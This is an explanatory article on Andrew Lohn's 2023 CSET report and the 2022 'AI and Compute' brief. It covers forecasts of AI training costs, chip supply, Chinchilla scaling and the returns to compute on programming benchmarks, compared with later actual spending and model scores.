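# Andrew Lohn's 2023 forecast of AI training costs and the returns to scaling

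## The report and the 2022 forecast behind it

*Scaling AI* is a policy report by Andrew Lohn on the cost of building ever larger AI models and how much the extra spending improves them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published it in December 2023. Its main figures are for computer programming. Lohn estimated that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted its pass rate, the share of programs it writes that solve the set problem, from about 65% to about 75%. By his estimate, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one about 90%. Developers had already beaten those numbers without building a bigger model. The record in November 2023 was 94.4%, set by an adapted version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

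Lohn concluded that more computing would keep improving AI, but at a steeply rising cost, and that growth among the largest models already seemed to be slowing. The billion- and trillion-dollar models are hypothetical, and Lohn gave no dates for them.

Lohn was a senior fellow at CSET. By the time the report came out, he was also Director for Emerging Technology on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. He held that post under an agreement that lets outside experts work in government. According to the author note, he finished the work before starting there. He also discloses in the note that he did paid red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) on language models from Meta and OpenAI while preparing the report. The cost estimates use published cloud prices and public statements, so readers can check them without inside knowledge.

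The report follows a 2022 CSET brief, *AI and Compute*, which Lohn wrote with the research analyst Micah Musser. The dates and dollar amounts in the brief are easy to misread.

### Compute and its units

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Training is the long calculation that sets the parameters. The computer runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

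Both take compute, meaning an amount of calculation. The smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training takes so many FLOP that researchers often count in petaFLOPS-days instead. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second, about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. An ordinary laptop would need about a year to do the same work. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

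Developers do this work on accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Many developers rent accelerators by the hour from cloud companies, so Lohn could estimate a model's cost from its compute alone.

### A line that had to break

The 2022 brief starts from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, the year a system called AlexNet made deep learning popular. That is growth of about 11.5 times a year. In under six years, the compute used in the largest run had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting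 AI compute trends*, was already working through what would happen if experiments kept growing that fast.

Lohn and Musser converted computation into dollars. A rented Google TPU v3 running at its advertised top speed would take about 57 hours to do one petaFLOPS-day of computation, at a cost of about $450. At that price, training GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million. They knew this was low, since no chip runs at its advertised speed for long (30 to 50% of it is a good result), and thought $4.6 million was more realistic. They deliberately kept the low price to avoid being accused of exaggerating the problem.

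By the end of 2021, the trendline had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days for one model, at a cost of more than $450 million. The 2022 forecast extended the trendline and compared the projected cost with that of some famously expensive projects.

| The largest model would cost as much as | Amount | Date on the trendline |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
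| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of today's economy | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Chips are getting cheaper, but far too slowly to change the forecast much. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, which was faster than the recent record, the cost of the largest model would double about every four months instead of every 3.4, and it would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. With a doubling every four years, it would pass GDP in November 2026. Lohn and Musser's range of two to four years has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year, or a doubling roughly every 2.6 years, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

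Lohn and Musser used the projected cost of $13 billion for a model in May 2023 to argue that the trend could not continue, because it soon led to absurd costs. They were not predicting that anyone would spend that much. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and thought it might already have broken.

Training compute had probably already fallen behind the trend. When OpenAI released GPT-3, the trendline stood at about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, more than five times what GPT-3 used. Nvidia's engineers had estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, and such a model would have been a year behind the trendline if it had appeared in October 2021. The brief also states that the old doubling time held more or less without interruption up to GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A critical post titled *"AI and Compute"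 trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021 and dated the end of the trend to about when OpenAI published the trend.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend of 11.5-fold growth a year would break. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The trendline had reached that size by about September 2022, and by June 2026 it was some ten thousand times higher. But whether the trend would break was the easier part of the question, because growth could fall well below that rate and still be very fast. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

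### Whether there would be enough chips

After money, the next of the brief's three limits was the number of chips in existence. Lohn and Musser had no direct count, so they estimated it from sales figures. The industry shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and at that rate Nvidia's share of about 15% came to some 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assigned them the same share of its units, about 28 million. Nvidia held about 80% of the data center market, so adding the other makers brought the total to 35 million accelerators a year.

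They assumed that a chip lasts three years, so by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would need every accelerator in every data center, running without pause for all three years. They pointed out that their chip count was almost certainly too high, because data-center chips cost more than gaming chips and the same revenue therefore comes from fewer units. Not all of those chips were available for training either, since Nvidia had claimed that inference takes 80 to 90% of AI computing. But the trendline is so steep that even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only a year.

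Epoch AI measures the supply of AI chips in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) with the same peak speed. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the figures are estimates from company accounts and press reports, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. The world stock had roughly tripled within the year. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing about six times in 2023. Additions were still large in the third quarter of 2026, when shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

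That is a very large expansion, but even in the best year it was far less than 11.5 times a year. Limited supply alone would have kept growth below the trendline, as the brief said.

Chip scarcity has so far limited the frontier companies less than a reader in 2022 might have expected, though. OpenAI's computing power grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Even then, the company used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. They could therefore grow faster than the total chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Scarcity affected prices instead. Lohn and Musser had warned that computing might become more expensive if demand outran supply, and the rental price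 of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Developers can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. Epoch AI considers a case where the top two developers hold 20% of it and quadruple their own compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production does, and Epoch AI doubts that production could keep up without a dramatic acceleration of the whole economy. The 2022 forecast made the same argument, but with faster growth and an earlier limit.

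### Whether anyone could make the chips work together

The third limit was engineering, and here Lohn and Musser committed themselves further than they needed to. Developers used to speed up training by giving each processor a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so engineers have to cut the model itself into pieces. The example in the brief is Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021. Each copy took up 280 GPUs: the engineers divided its layers among 35 servers, and spread each layer over the eight GPUs in a server. Several copies ran at once. (Lohn and Musser give a total of 4,480 GPUs but mention eight copies, which would make 2,240.)

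Each piece of a model split across chips has to pass its results to others many times a second, and the chips spend more time waiting as their number grows. Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether engineers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors.

Those doubts have not held up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, partly because chips improved and partly because the systems used more of them. Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI's record of the largest single AI data center begins at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and passes 100,000 that September with Colossus 1 in Memphis. It reached 470,000 in December 2025, at a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, and 760,000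 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. The forecast for July 2026 was 1.1 million at Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, and by November Epoch AI was treating that site as the largest in the world.

The chips in one building may not all train one model, since much of this capacity answers users' questions or runs smaller experiments. But at the speed Lohn and Musser assumed for each chip, 4,480 GPUs would have needed more than 21 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Faster chips explain part of the difference between that and the actual training time, and the rest must come from engineers getting far more chips to work together. Of the three limits in the brief, Lohn and Musser seem to have overrated coordination the most.

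### The advice, and a survey of researchers

Lohn and Musser looked to better algorithms for progress if compute could not keep growing at the old rate. They acknowledged that algorithmic gains had been much smaller than the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest models rose 300,000-fold. Still, some famous results had been inexpensive. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

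They therefore advised the US government to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computers, through AI education and more visas for skilled researchers. They also recommended that the National AI Research Resource, a planned public facility for researchers, offer technical training as well as machines. Finally, they wanted the owners of large models to let vetted outside researchers use those models, so that the field would not depend on a few rich institutions.

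In April 2023 CSET published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey by Musser, Lohn and three colleagues on whether AI researchers felt short of people or of computers. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how it worked in *Resource Democratization*. The team collected contact details for 27,172 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, most of them in June 2022. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities and 29% in industry.

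Ninety percent of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the past ten years, more than for any other factor, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would over the next ten. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%.

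This is decent support for the advice on talent, at least for ordinary AI research. Support for the advice on technical training is weaker. When the survey asked what the government could provide, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute, but only 148 chose technical staff, which is close to training but not the same. Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. The heaviest users worried most about having enough, which led Gelles and colleagues to warn that giving everyone compute might widen the gap between heavy and light users.

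But the 2022 brief was about the largest models, and few of the respondents built those. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute does constrain progress on more general models. Musser drew on this difference in an op-ed for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, where he called language models "important but anomalous" and urged Congress to fund the research that industry neglects. That is a sensible case for what a government should fund, but it doesn't settle what drives progress at the frontier. The respondents' belief in the importance of algorithms is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, the survey team acknowledged that researchers find progress through computing power alone less interesting than progress through their own ideas, and may therefore expect less from it.

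Better algorithms don't necessarily make compute less important. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost. Developers who find such savings use some of them to train larger models. If so, talent and compute each make the other more valuable, and the 2022 advice presents a partly false choice between them.

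## What training costs, and what companies have spent

Lohn and Musser's 2022 brief estimated training costs along a trendline. For the 2023 report, Lohn estimated the costs of individual models, including some that nobody had built, from what cloud companies charge for AI chips.

### From compute to dollars

The method is one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per GPU-hour) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip. Lohn chose Nvidia's A100 and assumed it performs 163 trillion operations a second, or 5.87 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. Narayanan and colleagues measured this speed, which is 52% of the A100's advertised maximum, while running a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of these chips (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

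Lohn priced training at Amazon's rates for eight A100s, which were $32.77 an hour on demand or $11.57 with a three-year commitment ($4.10 or $1.45 per GPU-hour). For example, training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s would take about a month, or some 740,000 GPU-hours, and cost $3 million on demand. This falls between the $1.65 million and $4.6 million that the 2022 brief gave for the same model.

OpenAI had said that it spent $100 million on GPT-4 but kept the amount of compute secret, so Lohn used the formula in reverse to estimate how much compute the money would buy.

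| | On demand | Three-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.10 | $1.45 |
| GPU-hours for $100 million | 24.4 million | 69.1 million |
| Compute | 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |

Epoch AI later estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within this range. So the formula gives the right order of magnitude, even though Lohn had to assume that the whole $100 million was spent on chips for the final training run that produced the released model, and none on staff or earlier experiments.

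### Two prices for a trillion parameters

Lohn puts the cost of training a trillion-parameter model at $25 million or $650 million, depending on how much text is used.

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to make models larger. The usual advice came from OpenAI's scaling laws, fitted equations that predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. A developer with ten times the compute was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Narayanan and colleagues assumed that a trillion-parameter model would need 450 billion tokens and that 3,072 A100 GPUs would take 84 days to train it. That is 6.2 million GPU-hours, or $25 million at the on-demand price.

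Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice was wrong. The team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best combination at each level of compute. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was four times larger but was trained on far less text. Chinchilla used the same compute and scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The team's rule became known as the Chinchilla trend.

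The rule makes very large models much more expensive. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, which would take 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 47 times the text and 35 times the compute in Nvidia's plan.

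Lohn's cost estimate for this model doesn't follow from his own inputs, though. In an endnote he lists 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 163 trillion operations a second per chip and $32.77 an hour for eight chips, and arrives at $649 million. Those inputs require 216 million GPU-hours, which at $4.10 each cost about $887 million. His figure matches a price of $3.00 per GPU-hour, and it is unclear where that price came from. At the three-year price the model would cost $313 million, so $650 million is still a reasonable middle value, but a rough one.

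The speed is also a little optimistic. To save memory, Nvidia's software repeats part of each calculation, and Narayanan and colleagues count the repeated work in their 163 trillion operations per second, but the Chinchilla figures leave it out. A developer whose software worked the same way would need a third more GPU-hours, which would bring the on-demand price to about $1.2 billion.

The compute estimate is also somewhat uncertain. The largest model used to fit the trend had 16 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets. If so, a trillion-parameter model would need even more text and compute than they projected.

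Newer chips lower the price somewhat. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply the same formula to Nvidia's H800, which has about three times the A100's rated speed. They assume that developers get 15 to 35% of that speed in the main part of training and pay $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. With those inputs, the trillion-parameter model would cost about $150 million to $710 million.

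### How large GPT-4 was

Lohn also used the Chinchilla trend to estimate GPT-4's parameter count from its compute, but he gives two different ranges. The appendix gives 327 to 550 billion, while the main text cites the appendix for a range of 369 to 520 billion. The top of the main-text range is about 1.4 times the bottom, which on this trend corresponds to a factor of two in compute. That would fit the 50% discount Lohn mentions for three-year customers of Microsoft, whose cloud OpenAI uses. He probably calculated one range from Microsoft's prices and the other from Amazon's.

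Neither range is likely to describe the real model. Lohn found it credible that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a set of smaller models joined so that each query goes to the most suitable ones. According to the rumor he cites, the relevant size was 220 billion parameters. Developers have good reason to stay below the Chinchilla size because smaller models cost less to run.

Lohn and Musser had made their own estimate of GPT-4's training cost in the 2022 brief, more than a year before OpenAI released the model. They defined GPT-4 as a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. They used OpenAI's older equations to calculate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million.

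Lohn and Musser's compute estimate was about twice Epoch AI's current estimate, which is a good result for a model that nobody outside OpenAI had seen. Their cost estimate was twice what OpenAI reported, so their price per unit of compute was almost exactly right. But their parameter count was more than 30 times too high, even compared with Lohn's later estimates. On the Chinchilla trend, a model of that size would need about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times the brief's estimate. They came close on compute partly by luck, because they had assumed a far larger model trained on far too little text.

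### What a training run costs a company that owns its chips

Cloud prices include the cloud company's profit, and the largest developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore estimated the amortized cost, which is the share of the chips' purchase price attributed to one training run. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones come out, and charged each run for the value lost while it was using the chips. A three-month run on new chips would cost about 8% of what the company paid for them. Networking equipment and electricity add to this cost.

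By this method, GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, more than any other run in the study. Google's Gemini Ultra came next at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, so a company needed 20 times the cost of the run before it could start training. Upfront costs are much larger now. In 2026, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

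The $40 million is consistent with OpenAI's $100 million. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on cloud prices are about twice as high on average, which would put GPT-4's final run at around $80 million. They also estimated the hardware cost of the model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million. Researchers' pay would add tens of millions more. OpenAI's round number could refer to any of these, so Lohn made a reasonable but uncertain guess when he used it for the final run alone.

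The same study covers 41 frontier models, which Cottier and colleagues define as those among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. The amortized cost of training them grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 onward, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that growth continued, the most expensive publicly announced run would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

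The cost of known runs has grown more slowly than that. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, using the same kind of amortized estimate. By July 2026 the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That is a doubling every year, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to about $740 million. The record covers only models with a cost estimate, and companies publish less about their largest models than they used to, so some more expensive runs have probably gone uncounted.

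Lohn's formula, with its 2023 prices, gives a cost of $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion for Grok 4, the largest known training run by compute. That is probably well above what xAI paid, because newer chips perform more computation per dollar and the company has its own data centers. The formula still works, but its prices go out of date within a few years.

### The trendline and the real runs

These estimates show how far actual training costs fell below the 2022 trendline, which Lohn and Musser had extended to show that it could not last.

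| Date | Largest model on the 2022 trendline | Most expensive known run by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | $2–3 million (Megatron-Turing NLG) |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | $3.3 million (Google's Minerva) |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | $40 million (GPT-4) |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | at least $40 million (GPT-4) |
| June 2026 | US GDP | about $400 million |

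The figures for actual costs in 2021 and 2022 come from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier study by Ben Cottier. They are low, and Cottier thought the true costs could be several times higher. Other estimates for PaLM, a Google model of the same size as Minerva, ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. Even ten times the listed cost would leave Minerva a factor of 100 below the trendline, and by 2026 the gap had grown to a factor of tens of thousands.

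Cottier criticized the brief's $450 million figure as far too high for any training run in 2021, and was 70% confident that the real maximum was below $45 million. That was almost certainly correct, but it is a weak objection to the brief because Lohn and Musser gave $450 million as the trendline's value and argued that real models had already fallen behind the trend.

The data in the January 2023 study suggested that the cost of the largest runs would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cottier agreed with Lohn and Musser's central argument, that spending could not plausibly approach US GDP before 2030, and partly for that reason lowered the factor to about 2. A further cut, to 1.6, followed an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cottier meant these rates as averages over the decades until AI transforms the economy, so a few years of data can't show which is most accurate. So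 far, the cost of known runs has grown at almost exactly the middle rate, a factor of 2 a year.

Cottier also forecast that the most expensive run at the start of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. That looks about right. OpenAI spent around $500 million on all its final runs of 2024 combined, so its largest single run can't have cost much more than he expected.

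### Experiments cost more than the final run

Lohn's prices cover only the final training run. Before that run, a company has to test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that it will never release. Its R&D compute is the compute it uses for all of this work and for the final runs.

Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. They found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

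| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs is for one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs would be about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute, close to the shares of the other two companies. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the actual FLOP.

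A "billion-dollar model" in Lohn's sense would cost its developer much more than a billion dollars. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, the developer would also spend about $9 billion on other computing. A company behind the leaders might avoid much of that spending by copying what already works. Denain and Wu looked for this effect. MiniMax's higher share fits it, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

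These figures also complicate one of Lohn's main conclusions, that paying for research into better methods may be more efficient than paying for larger training runs. At OpenAI, research already used most of the R&D compute in 2024. Companies do face the choice he describes, but those that choose research still need an enormous number of chips.

### The whole compute bill

A company's total compute bill is larger still, because it also covers the chips that run its models for customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

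Lohn wrote in 2023 that companies appeared more reluctant to increase their spending. He was wrong about total spending on compute, as Anthropic's yearly rate has since risen about ninetyfold. His claim is more defensible for single training runs, because the cost of the most expensive known run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4.

Companies' total spending on compute has now passed some of the sums that Lohn and Musser used to show how absurd the trendline would become. No known training run has come close to the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson, but OpenAI plans to spend almost four times that amount on compute in 2026. The most expensive known training run would account for less than 1% of that planned spending.

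## How much performance more spending buys

Lohn took his performance figures from a graph in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The graph follows a scaling law, and most scaling laws are power laws. In the simplest form,

error = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and a and k are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the error by the same number, 10^k. If k is 0.17, for example, the error falls by about a third each time. A developer who spends an extra $9 million to remove a third of the error must spend an extra $90 million to remove a third of what remains, and $900 million for the step after that. Returns therefore diminish even when the law holds perfectly.

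### The programming curve

OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and tests check whether the code works. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The graph covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest group. Each model wrote many programs for each problem. OpenAI took the logarithm of the share that passed for each problem, averaged these over the problems and reversed the sign. This "negative mean log pass rate" is the error in the power law.

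The law predicted performance well up to GPT-4. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance based on models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group of problems was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

Lohn redrew the graph in more familiar units. He set the cost of GPT-4's compute at $100 million and converted the logarithms back to percentages, which gave a success rate of about 64% for a $10 million model and 74% for GPT-4.

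Lohn's percentages tend to understate the chance that a program works, which is what he called them. He got them by undoing an average of logarithms, which gives a geometric mean, and that is lower than the ordinary average unless every problem is equally hard for the model. If a model always solves one problem and solves another a quarter of the time, its average chance of success is 62.5%, but Lohn's method gives 50%. GPT-4's real success rate on the 23 problems was therefore probably above 74%, but the graph doesn't show the pass rates for individual problems, which are needed to calculate how far above.

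Lohn also compared this curve with the 94.4% record, which covers the whole benchmark. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole benchmark in OpenAI's test. He noticed the gap between 67% and 74% and suggested the right reason in an endnote. The mismatch works against his argument because it makes the improvement from adapting GPT-4 look smaller than it was.

His figures for models beyond $100 million are much less certain. OpenAI's equation has only two constants, so the points at $10 million and $100 million determine both. A calculation that isn't in Lohn's report gives k ≈ 0.17 and the results in the last column.

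| | Lohn's curve | Plain power law through his first two points |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% | about 82% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% | about 94% |
| Cost of reaching 94.4% | over $1 quadrillion | about $1.6 trillion |

The curves nearly agree at a billion dollars but differ by a factor of more than 600 on the cost of matching the record, probably because Lohn added a third constant. OpenAI's equation for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, includes a floor that no amount of compute can remove, but its equation for pass rates does not. Lohn fitted power laws with three constants to Meta's LLaMA models in an appendix, and he may have done the same here. A curve with a floor that passes through 64%, 74% and 91% levels off at around 95%, so the cost rises without limit as the curve approaches that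 ceiling.

We can't tell from the data which curve is right, because no model on the graph cost more than $100 million. Rounding errors also matter when extrapolating this far. If the two starting points are each off by half a percentage point, the cost of reaching 94.4% under the plain power law could be anywhere from about $600 billion to $5.5 trillion. OpenAI had tested its law over a thousandfold increase in compute, but Lohn's trillion-dollar model would use ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-4, and his quadrillion-dollar model ten million times as much. The billion-dollar estimate is a fair guess at how GPT-4's design would have performed with ten times the compute, but the larger figures mostly reflect the choice of equation.

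### What later models scored

OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored above 94.4%, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Lohn looked up the record. Even by mid-2026, no training run with a public cost estimate had cost more than about $400 million. OpenAI published the scores below in *simple-evals*, a collection of its test results. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

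| Model | Version | HumanEval | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 83.7% | 42.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 39.0% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 96.3% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 88.6% | 69.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 94.5% | 66.3% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini, high effort | April 2025 | 99.3% | 81.3% | 19.3% |

Lohn's curve gives about 80% for a $500 million model. GPT-4o scored 91% on a set that includes harder problems, and it almost certainly cost less, because OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs of 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.0%.

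Some of the improvement may not be real. The problems have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them. OpenAI also warns that scores depend on how the prompt is worded, and it doesn't list the number of attempts behind each score. By 2025, HumanEval scores no longer separated the best models. The o3 model scored only 88.4%, even though it beat o4-mini on several of the other tests.

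Gains were larger on harder tests, which are more informative. On GPQA, OpenAI's best score nearly doubled in 17 months. New tests also became easy quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a two-month-old test of how well models use software tools.

### Where the gains came from

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and its scores give some idea of how much scale improves performance. It did far better than GPT-4o on science and factual questions but slightly worse on HumanEval. GPT-4.1, released two months later, beat GPT-4.5 by six points on HumanEval and nearly matched it on GPQA, but scored 21 points lower on factual questions. These scores fit Lohn's earlier suggestion that answering questions on any subject takes many parameters because the model has to store so much information.

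Better algorithms and data probably account for much of GPT-4.1's improvement. OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to separate the effect of algorithms from that of data, or to rule out other differences.

OpenAI trained o4-mini with reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems, often with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Such models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The resulting model was very strong on programming and science but poor on facts, which is a good sign that the improvement didn't come from size.

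The effect of extra computing at inference is easier to isolate because OpenAI tested the same trained model at different levels of effort. Going from low to high effort raised o4-mini's score from 73.6% to 81.3% on GPQA and from 95.9% to 99.3% on HumanEval.

The record Lohn cited also resulted from more computing at inference. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write several programs, run them against tests it had also written, and use the failures to write better ones. With five programs in each of eight rounds, the system could try up to 40 before submitting one. A later version of the paper lowered the score to 92.7% and put plain GPT-4 at 80.1%. The same method raised the score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, from 46.9% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 83.8%, higher than plain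 GPT-4's.

Lohn was right that ingenuity could outperform a larger training run, and there is now much better evidence for this than he had. But he contrasted ingenuity with investment, and the two are hard to separate. A developer pays for training once, but pays for search or long reasoning on every query. Zhou and colleagues list the extra computing their method needs as one of its main limitations. Finding better methods is expensive too, as OpenAI's spending on experiments shows. Companies improved on the returns on Lohn's curve by using their compute differently, but they also used more of it.

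### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Lohn's curve is smooth, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, but PaLM, trained with five times the compute, beat chance. If many important abilities behave like this, a curve like Lohn's is a poor guide to what the next model will do.

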